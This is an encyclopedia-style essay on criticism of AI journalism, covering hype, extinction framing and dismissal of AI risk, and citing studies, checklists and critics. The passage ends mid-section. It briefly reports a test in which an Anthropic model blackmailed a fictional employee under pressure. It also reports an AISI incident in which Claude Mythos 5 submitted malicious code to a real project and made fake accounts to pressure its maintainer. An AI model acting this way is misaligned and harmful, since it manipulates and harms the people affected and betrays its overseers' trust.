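# Criticism of AI journalism: hype, doom framing and access to lab leaders

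## The complaint that coverage repeats company hype

Most reporters who cover artificial intelligence depend on companies for basic facts. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models, decide when to release a product, hold the data used to build it and usually run the first tests. A reporter on deadline can quote a company's announcement within an hour, but checking it takes longer, requires technical knowledge that many reporters lack and sometimes requires access that only the company can grant.

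Critics make four complaints about AI journalism. The first is that reporters repeat AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence given for them. The second is about doom framing, which presents AI news mainly as a story about whether AI will destroy humanity. The third is the reverse, and comes from people who take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They say reporters dismiss a real danger. The fourth is about access journalism, which depends on interviews and exclusives from powerful people and may be less critical of them to keep that access. These complaints conflict less than they seem to, since one newspaper can run a credulous product story and a frightening extinction story in the same week.

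### The 2022 checklist

The most detailed criticism of hype comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University. *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022) groups under four headings the recurring faults they found in more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They give no rate for any pitfall, so the list does not show how common each one is.

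Some of the pitfalls concern comparisons between software and people. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that readers who are told a program learns or acts like a person will expect it to manage on its own like a person. The New York Times wrote that artificial intelligence was "starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms", without mentioning teachers or vendors in the sentence. Pictures also encourage the comparison, as when CNN used a humanoid robot to illustrate an article about software that finds patterns in financial data. Comparisons of skill mislead less obviously, because a test usually covers only part of a job. A program that spots disease in a scan performs one step of a diagnosis, and a headline that compares it with doctors leaves out the other steps.

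A second set of pitfalls covers claims that are exaggerated, false or impossible to check. The worry is that readers who are told of a revolution every week will become unable to recognise a real advance. The checklist faults the Financial Times for relaying, without challenge, the view of OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman that AI may matter more than the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions combined. A reporter may print that opinion, but Altman sells the product, and the article gives readers no way to judge his forecast.

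Kapoor and Narayanan's most detailed critique is of a December 2019 New York Times feature about AI in schools. They mark 19 faults in its 1,500 words, which mainly cover Bakpax, a product that graded photographs of handwritten homework and shut down in May 2022. The reporter wrote that the auto-grader "teaches itself how to score", but according to their checklist it only compared students' answers with correct answers that someone had entered. The reporter also wrote that studies show machine-learning systems outdoing human tutors, but the linked study does not mention machine learning. Phrases such as "read students' handwriting" match the company's website. The reporter wrote that online courses had "freed teachers from lecturing", although somebody has to record the lectures and maintain the material. The reporter mentioned privacy briefly, then went straight to the developer's reassurance.

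The factual errors are the strongest part of this case. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay introducing the checklist, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, also describes the feature as sourced almost entirely from company spokespeople, which slightly overstates the problem. Besides two company founders, the reporter quoted a teacher who used Bakpax and a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute. The feature also mentions that the Bakpax founder's previous education company had run into financial trouble, though it gives only the founder's explanation. It quotes no one who doubts the technology. The shutdown is weaker evidence than it seems, because start-ups with sound products also fail.

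Two pitfalls the essay describes involve sources who have something to sell. An article that quotes only the people who built a tool will probably be too optimistic about it, even if every quotation is accurate. The essay's example is a November 2021 Financial Times article on Sciolink, a product for supervising exams remotely. The article quoted almost nobody except Sciolink's creators and mentioned none of the objections that students, non-profit groups and US senators had already raised about bias, surveillance and doubtful validity in this kind of software.

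### Caveats and numbers

Six of the 18 pitfalls concern limitations that reporters leave out or push to the bottom. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of a buried limitation is a September 2019 CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". It covered a review of 20,500 research articles, fewer than 1% of which were robust enough to rely on. The reviewers pooled 14 studies and found that deep-learning programs correctly detected disease in 87% of cases and health professionals in 86%. Near the end of the CNN piece, an outside expert says the real story is how shoddy the general standard of evaluation is. Kapoor and Narayanan agree, and object that CNN put the point so late.

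They are right about the headline and the picture of a robot arm shaking a human hand, but less fair to the text. CNN's opening sentence ends by warning that a lack of good studies leaves the technology's real potential unclear, and the checklist quotes the sentence only up to the comma before that warning. The 1% figure comes a few paragraphs later. The story therefore included the caveat from the start, but the headline was written as if it didn't. That is still a serious fault because many people read only headlines, though the editor is more responsible for it than the reporter.

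Another pitfall is reporting performance figures without explaining them. The checklist cites a Bloomberg story about an algorithm that forecasts crime with "90% accuracy" and notes that the story never explains what the number means. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease. A tool that always answers "negative" is right about the 950 healthy people, so it is 95% accurate even though it finds none of the sick ones. A tool that catches 40 of the 50 sick people but raises false alarms for 60 healthy ones is right 930 times (40 + 890), so it is less accurate, at 93%, despite finding most of the cases. Readers therefore need to know how many cases were positive, how many the tool caught and how many false alarms it raised.

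Kapoor returned to this in July 2023 with the reporters Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, in a guide for the *Columbia Journalism Review* that also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They tell reporters to ask whether a tool earned its high score on data held back from the original collection or in realistic use, and which kind of error does more harm. In cancer screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary test, while a miss can mean a tumour isn't treated early. As a warning, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis that Epic, a large US health software company, released in 2016. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had validated it. When a University of Michigan team did so in 2021, the tool fell far short of Epic's claims. Reporters at Stat News kept investigating, and a year later Epic stopped selling the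 one-size-fits-all version.

No one independent checked the product for five years, but journalists then helped to get it withdrawn. The guide has similar examples, including an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* of a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam that performed little better than random guessing. Because reporters have produced some of the best evidence against company claims, the complaint about hype applies to routine coverage.

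### The expert as skeptic

A reporter can also include a caveat in full and still weaken it by how they introduce the person who gives it. In April 2022 *The New York Times Magazine* ran a long article on language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, and wrote that "some skeptics argue" the software is capable only of blind mimicry. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and one of those critics, published a detailed reply. Kapoor and Narayanan treated her objection to the word "skeptic" as a separate pitfall. They argue that the word portrays a specialist as failing to see the technology's potential and spares the writer from engaging with the specialist's argument. They also credit Bender with warning against grand phrases for ordinary operations, such as "the elemental act of next-word prediction".

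Later coverage in the same newspaper supports the objection. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Hanna Barakat (2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that the newspaper called people inside the industry "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". Civil society groups and academics appeared less often, and usually as contrarians.

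Bender's second dispute was with the BBC, whose journalist interviewed Bender in May 2024 for an article about recipes written by chatbots. Bender explained that a chatbot puts out likely sequences of words, and described how someone might instead design a recipe program around a structured database of ingredients. The published article had Bender "concede" that more sophisticated AI may help with recipes in future. It also quoted Bender as saying that one needs a well-defined research question "[to give the AI]". The BBC had added the bracketed words. *Correcting the Record* (Bender, 2024) explains that the research question belonged to a hypothetical engineer building such a system and was not something to give an AI.

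Square brackets tell careful readers that an editor has added something, but readers expect the addition to clarify, and this one changed who was doing the research. Bender's objection to "concede" rests partly on a position that few reporters share, that "AI" is not one thing and that nobody should describe such systems as sophisticated. In the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender still argues that the phrase was a marketing term from its first use, in a 1955 funding proposal. Journalists who reject that view should still quote Bender accurately.

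### Counting the coverage

Individual examples cannot show what is typical, so researchers use content analysis, which means coding many news items by fixed rules and counting what they contain. In the study that critics cite most often, from 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford analysed eight months of AI reporting in six UK outlets. The main result, given in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, is that nearly 60% of articles centred on industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia, according to Rasmus Kleis Nielsen's May 2024 overview of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

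Nielsen also cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies. Most of those studies found that coverage was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms. Nielsen concludes that industry sources lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims at face value. But many people in the industry disagree, Nielsen reports, and complain in private of relentlessly negative articles obsessed with "killer robots".

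The UK figures are weaker evidence of hype than they look. A new product is legitimate news, so the 60% figure shows what prompted the coverage but little about how well reporters handled it. A third of sources is a large share but not a majority. Barakat found a far higher share in The New York Times in early 2024, where 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. That study covers three months of one newspaper and counts people quoted, while the UK study counted distinct sources, so the two numbers don't establish a trend.

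An article can be positive about AI and still be accurate, so tone alone does not establish hype. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) coded the balance of benefits and costs separately from grandiose language in 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained no hype rhetoric, and language of disappointment about AI falling short of earlier promises was more common than hype. Where grandiose claims did appear, they usually filled only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry with a stake in the product.

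This is the best evidence against the strong form of the complaint. It covers the months just before Kapoor and Narayanan published, and one of the newspapers they criticise most. The same study also contains the best evidence for the narrower form, that sourcing and tone go together:

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
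| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" here includes university researchers describing systems they are building. They were noticeably positive about their own work, so an academic title does not make a source independent. The table cannot prove that the sources cause the tone, because a story's subject can affect both. Whatever the reporter's habits, a story about a product launch will quote the vendor and list benefits, and a story about a wrongful arrest will do neither. Newsrooms also differed. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% in the New York Times still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

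All of that predates ChatGPT, whose release by OpenAI in late 2022 multiplied the volume of coverage. Newer studies differ on tone, partly because they measure different things. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classed 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, leaving about three quarters neutral. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to identify the lessons of whole articles published by 12 English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. Caution was the lesson more often in North American articles than in those from China, India or the Middle East.

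Piper and Pearman estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for articles from the same outlets that mentioned AI without being about it. This comparison bears directly on hype because it shows that North American news is negative in general and treats AI somewhat more gently than other subjects. Once they adjusted for negative sentiment, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Readers who notice only the negative tone of American AI stories could easily mistake the general tone of the news for particular hostility to AI.

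Coverage is more uneven in whom it features than in its tone. Carma, a firm that measures media coverage, evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025 across 37 markets. In Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, OpenAI accounts for 22% of coverage of AI companies, compared with 4% for Anthropic, and Altman accounts for 33% of coverage of AI leaders. These figures suggest how much a few companies determine what gets covered, though prominence is not the same as praise. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype to journalism's own norms and digital media's algorithms as well as to the promises of a technology elite, which would mean that better press releases would not end it.

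### The checklist in 2026

The advice on sources, caveats and numbers still holds because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. Companies have the same reasons to overstate a strong product as a weak one, and reporters need to ask the same questions about a 95% score either way.

The warnings about comparing AI with humans have held up less well. The checklist treats it as a mistake to say that AI systems act without human supervision, or even to imply that they may soon do so. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal, now routinely do much of this work unsupervised. The checklist also states that AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings, which was fair about a program for reading scans but is wrong about a general-purpose model. One of its examples of an unjustified claim is a 2021 New York Times prediction that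 clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". ChatGPT came out about two months after the checklist did. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that the article gave no evidence for its prediction, but calling an unsupported forecast hype does not show that it is false.

A workable rule for 2026 would replace the ban on language that presents AI as an agent with a requirement to establish who set the task, what the system did on its own, and where a person stepped in or checked the result. Comparisons with human skill would likewise need to state the tasks, the people and the conditions. Evidence on current usage supports this approach. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, searched 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024 and identified 1,631 that centred on language models. Of these, 45.5% presented the model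 as doing something, but only 8.8% went further and attributed a mind to it, with words such as "thinks". Some of that 8.8% did so to criticize the model, for example by calling a chatbot a "bullshitter".

Other critics of the industry doubt that correcting exaggerated claims is worth so much effort. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay from 2025, grants that marketing departments and journalists constantly spread misinformation, but argues that correcting it is often irrelevant to the most pressing problems with AI. That is a fair objection to critics who do nothing else, but it doesn't excuse reporters who print false claims.

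Kapoor and Narayanan's revision log for the checklist records small corrections and some added citations, and ends on 30 September 2022, the day they published the checklist. They have since renamed their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, after their thesis that AI is a "normal technology". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the change as a shift away from debunking near-term hype. They have not stopped entirely. In May 2026, days after Google showed a new agent app at its developer conference, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, published an examination of what Google's agents had built.

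## The complaint that coverage spreads fear of extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours. The statement contained no argument and no estimate of how likely extinction was. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it.

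The press had already taken up the theme, and in June *Time* magazine printed "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover with the letters A and I highlighted. The same month, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Critics of doom framing have since made two quite different arguments: that talk of extinction is a form of AI hype, and that it is a panic that produces bad laws.

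### Bender and Hanna's argument

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the first case in 2023 in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They expanded it into a book, *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025). Their argument has three premises.

The first argument is that fears of extinction rest on weak research and a false picture of language models. In the 2023 article, Hanna and Bender write that these models produce fluent text without understanding it, "let alone the ability to reason", and compare them to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. Companies produce much of the research that suggests the models can reason, and they keep their data secret. The article cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data,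 which nobody outside the company could test because OpenAI would not even describe the data. People who predict catastrophe then cite such papers as evidence.

The second premise is that warnings of danger advertise the product, since a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. Bender and Hanna call the supposed danger "a splashy way to hype their power" that attracts investment or research money, in a passage of their book quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. They accept that some people who sign public warnings are sincere.

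The third is that extinction talk draws attention away from harms already attributed to AI systems, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions. The book opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. It then turns to Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. A search of 49 million photos had matched his driver's licence to footage of a theft that someone else committed. Three years later another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and spent eleven hours in custody.

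Bender and Hanna conclude that the public and lawmakers should discard the framing. For journalists, that would mean no longer treating extinction as an open question. They still held this view in May 2026, when their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* attacked a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted.

### Weiss-Blatt's "AI panic"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames the press more directly. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (April 2023), Weiss-Blatt complained that prestige outlets had taken up tabloid scaremongering. *Time* had just run an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the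 AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt later attributed such coverage to the readers it attracts. A *Guardian* writer had reported that an article on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as one on best cases, and an essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

Weiss-Blatt worries most about the regulation that follows. The year-end review *2024* (Techdirt, 2024) presents two cautionary tales. One is the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author later said the regulatory bar may be too high. The other is SB-1047, a California bill with strict liability for developers. Neither is good evidence that press panic leads to bad law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before ChatGPT, so the panic of 2023 can explain at most some later additions, such as the rules on general-purpose models. California's governor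 vetoed SB-1047, so nobody knows what it would have done.

Weiss-Blatt agrees with Bender and Hanna that Sam Altman's warnings serve as marketing for OpenAI. All three also dislike language that gives software human motives. But Bender and Hanna want much tighter regulation of the industry, aimed at current harms, including environmental damage. They would welcome stories about water use in place of stories about extinction, whereas Weiss-Blatt thinks the alarm about the environment is exaggerated too. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a review of a documentary in which Bender appears, Weiss-Blatt disputes the claim that data centres could leave people without drinking water. The review says that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion.

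### What language models can do

Two mathematical results from 2026 contradict the claim that language models cannot reason. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In November, a start-up's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that a proof-checking program had certified the result and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

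These results also answer the objection about secret training data, because the solution to a problem nobody had solved cannot have been in the data. One can still argue that a model does not understand a proof in the way a mathematician does, but that is a philosophical question and no longer a reason to think the systems are too weak to be dangerous. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of the book, correctly objects that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020.

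The complaint about evidence is stronger. Companies still publish results that outsiders cannot reproduce. Estimates of p(doom) are opinions, and the guests at Schumer's forum gave figures from 0 to 90%, which suggests that very little evidence constrains these estimates. A system's ability to prove a theorem also isn't evidence that it would resist human control.

Some reporting does make thin evidence look stronger. In the documentary that Weiss-Blatt reviewed, the director asks whether anybody taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, and a guest answers that it learned to do that on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that Anthropic's researchers put the model under heavy pressure and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got that behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a similar omission by OpenAI, whose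 system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's training and failures, included a frightening story about the model but left out the prompts and human interventions that produced it. Such an experiment can show that a model is capable of something under pressure, but readers who aren't told about the pressure will assume the model does it unprompted.

Even so, the first premise is wrong about where the fear came from. In 2000, more than two decades before GPT-4, Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which treats advanced AI as a threat to humanity. The case for existential risk may be wrong, but discrediting a few corporate papers from 2023 doesn't refute it.

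### Fear as advertising

Fear can sell AI. A recent Super Bowl commercial for Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant, showed it killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in various ways. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the more serious charge that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. Tobacco companies in the 1950s, by contrast, responded to unwelcome science by asking for more research.

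Reporters should check a warning from someone who has a motive for issuing it, just as the 2022 checklist advised them to check the promises of people with something to sell. But the motive doesn't show that the warning is false. Many people who issue warnings have no product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, and the protesters of the group Stop AI, whom Weiss-Blatt considers dangerously extreme, are mostly unpaid volunteers. Bender and Hanna can answer that research centres need money too, but that applies equally to centres that study current harms.

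If frightening claims about a model were only advertising, outsiders should find the model weaker than the company said. Anthropic's Claude Mythos allows a rough check. In April 2026 the BBC published an article about the company and the model, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". In comments reproduced in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender called the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and said they diverted attention from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

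Three months later, the claim of power had considerable support. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and it effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Cryptographers measure that strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work. If a scheme should take 2^128 steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times less work.

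Anthropic announced this result itself and had good reason to publicise it. The response from HAWK's designers is more telling, because they had a strong interest in defending their work but withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with nothing to sell, reported on a later version, Claude Mythos 5, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a July test with its cyber safeguards off, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the institute reported.

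Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its failure hurt no users, and breaking a signature scheme is far from causing human extinction. Mythos's results also don't affect Bender's other point, about labour and the environment. But the BBC gave its readers an explanation of why Anthropic might exaggerate, and that explanation was misleading about the model's ability to attack computer security. A better article would have reported the motive and then asked which of the company's claims an outsider could test.

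### Whether extinction stories distract readers

The third premise is the easiest to test, at least for individual readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Each participant read five headlines and opening lines about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter, and the third experiment asked for all three ratings.

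Headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not make people less worried about immediate harms on the same measure. Those ratings rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

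One result fits the distraction claim, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

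This is decent evidence that a few headlines do not push current harms out of a reader's mind. It doesn't show what years of such headlines do. The control group also read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story may replace one about a wrongful arrest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, rightly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

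For those institutions the evidence is patchier, and most of it dates from 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although it came after a year of talk about extinction. The UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later focused more on existential danger, which was connected with the subjects of three of its four round tables on risk. Funding for work on current harms continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, and Bender gained Twitter followers faster. Because ChatGPT was raising interest in everything to do with AI at the time, none of this shows what would have happened without the extinction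 stories, but it does make a large and immediate diversion of attention unlikely.

### Which risks the news reports

Content analysis can measure how much space newsrooms give to a risk, which is separate from how concerned readers are about it. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that described some negative effect and to sort those effects by type. One article could count under several types.

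| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
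| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appears in roughly 1,180 articles, fewer than 3% of those the team collected. Among articles about negative effects, 13.0% mention discrimination and bias alone, nearly twice the share that mention existential risk. By these numbers, the press did not abandon current harms for science fiction. Bender and Hanna's complaint is better supported on the environment, which received about a quarter as much coverage as extinction.

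The figures probably understate how prominent extinction was. Paywalls kept many articles out of the sample, and several of Weiss-Blatt's examples come from newspapers that charge for access. A *Time* cover counts the same as a paragraph near the end of a business story. Averaging over almost three years also obscures the burst of coverage in spring 2023. The sorting was also rough, because GPT-4o often chose a different category from the human coders, though usually a plausible one.

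Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the European and Middle Eastern articles and 6.7% of the North American ones, and African outlets mentioned it least. Across all countries, right-leaning outlets raised it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares six countries and finds large differences in coverage of the more ordinary risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms featured in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's negative effects and 25.1% of Israeli ones, while British and Australian outlets gave more space to deliberate misuse. In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets often covered different stories within the same risk category. Under safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with crude, easily broken guardrails,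 while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction. Under discrimination, the left reported Woodruff's arrest and biased mortgage software, and the right reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, calls such coverage on Fox News a "red-techno scare". Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so their percentages are less certain than the rest.

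This makes it hard to say what extinction stories displace. In right-leaning outlets, they may displace stories about "woke" chatbots rather than stories about facial recognition. Neither study tracks a newsroom's choices over time, so neither can show that one kind of story crowded out another.

### Whether reporters should drop the subject

Bender and Hanna's conclusion depends most on the first premise. Even if companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors and the stories take up some space, newspapers would still have to cover the danger if it were real. The second and third premises are reasons to cover it sceptically and in proportion. Only showing that the risk is negligible would justify dropping the coverage, and the part of the first premise that came closest to showing this was the claim that the models cannot reason. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial,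 takes its title from the opposing principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should discuss it. But anyone can use that principle to claim attention by describing a large enough disaster, and it doesn't help an editor decide how much space to allot.

Weiss-Blatt's advice to reporters in Freethink is more modest and more useful. It is to tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work, rather than to denounce every warning. Weiss-Blatt applies this test mainly to one side. *The AI Doomers' Playbook* traces the Future of Life Institute's money to Elon Musk, then quotes two Meta employees, one of them its chief AI scientist, against the institute and its allies. It names their employer but doesn't discuss what Meta, which was building and releasing its own models, stood to gain if the public stopped worrying.

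## The complaint that coverage dismisses the danger

Safety advocates, the people and groups who press for action against severe risks from advanced AI, instead object that reporters too often ask what the person giving a warning stands to gain without examining whether the warning is right. They also object when journalists call the risk science fiction, or treat the mistakes of today's models as proof that AI will stay weak.

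Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, has made this complaint several times. Hashim writes in its essay *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously* that most journalists answer any mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "an eyeroll and a scoff", and that many call it a marketing stunt. AGI has no agreed definition, but in the AXRP interview *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (2025), Hashim describes it as AI that can do all, or very nearly all, of what a human can. The Transformer essay compares journalists' dismissiveness with decades of climate coverage that presented scientists and doubters as evenly matched. The comparison makes the case for AI danger look stronger than it is, because climate scientists had temperature records and an agreed physical mechanism, while estimates of p(doom) rest on nothing comparable.

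Hashim's argument in Nieman Lab is stronger because it holds even if the forecasts are wrong. Hashim writes that almost everyone who engages seriously with the possibility of AGI works at an AI company, and that without regulation those companies can make decisions that affect everybody. If reporters treat the subject as a fringe concern, there will be no public debate about it.

Newsrooms also lack specialists. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites Hashim's estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. Its author is a colleague of Hashim's at Tarbell, which runs donor-funded fellowships for reporters. A reporter new to the subject can find out in an afternoon who profits from a warning, but judging whether the warning is sound takes much longer.

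Some coverage does dismiss the danger. The newsletter Disconnect called a machine takeover "not at all realistic" and said presenting it was "a calculated move". After the 2023 extinction statement, Vice quoted Emily Bender, who said it looked like a media stunt to distract people with "scifi scenarios". Quoting a critic is ordinary reporting, though. The BBC's April 2026 article about Claude Mythos is a better example because its subject was Anthropic's motive for the warnings.

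In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman accuses left-leaning journalists and academics of denying AI's progress as the right once denied climate change. His examples include Noam Chomsky's March 2023 op-ed in *The New York Times*, which described programs like ChatGPT as a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", and a *New Yorker* essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Bregman also complains that on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, no major news site put the news on its front page, and that *The Guardian* featured a *Vogue* cover with Anna Wintour and Meryl Streep instead.

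The examples show that prominent outlets printed confident claims about AI's limits that did not hold up. They are weaker evidence about news reporting, because two are opinion essays from early 2023 and the third is about the choice of stories on a single day. Bregman also exaggerates in writing that AI capabilities double every three months. The figures behind that claim cover only the length of coding tasks that models can complete, which rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to six hours in 2025, doubling about every four months.

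No content analysis described so far measured how often journalists dismiss existential risk. Allaham and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of articles about AI mentioned existential risk. This is consistent with journalists neglecting the subject, but it doesn't show that they dismiss it.

### Newton's two camps

The best-known quarrel over this complaint began in December 2024, when the journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in his newsletter, Platformer, after attending a conference on AI in Berkeley. Newton, who also co-hosts the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, divides critics of AI into two camps and sides with the insiders. People who build or study AI tend to believe that it is "real and dangerous", while outsiders who post about it online tend to believe that it is "fake and sucks".

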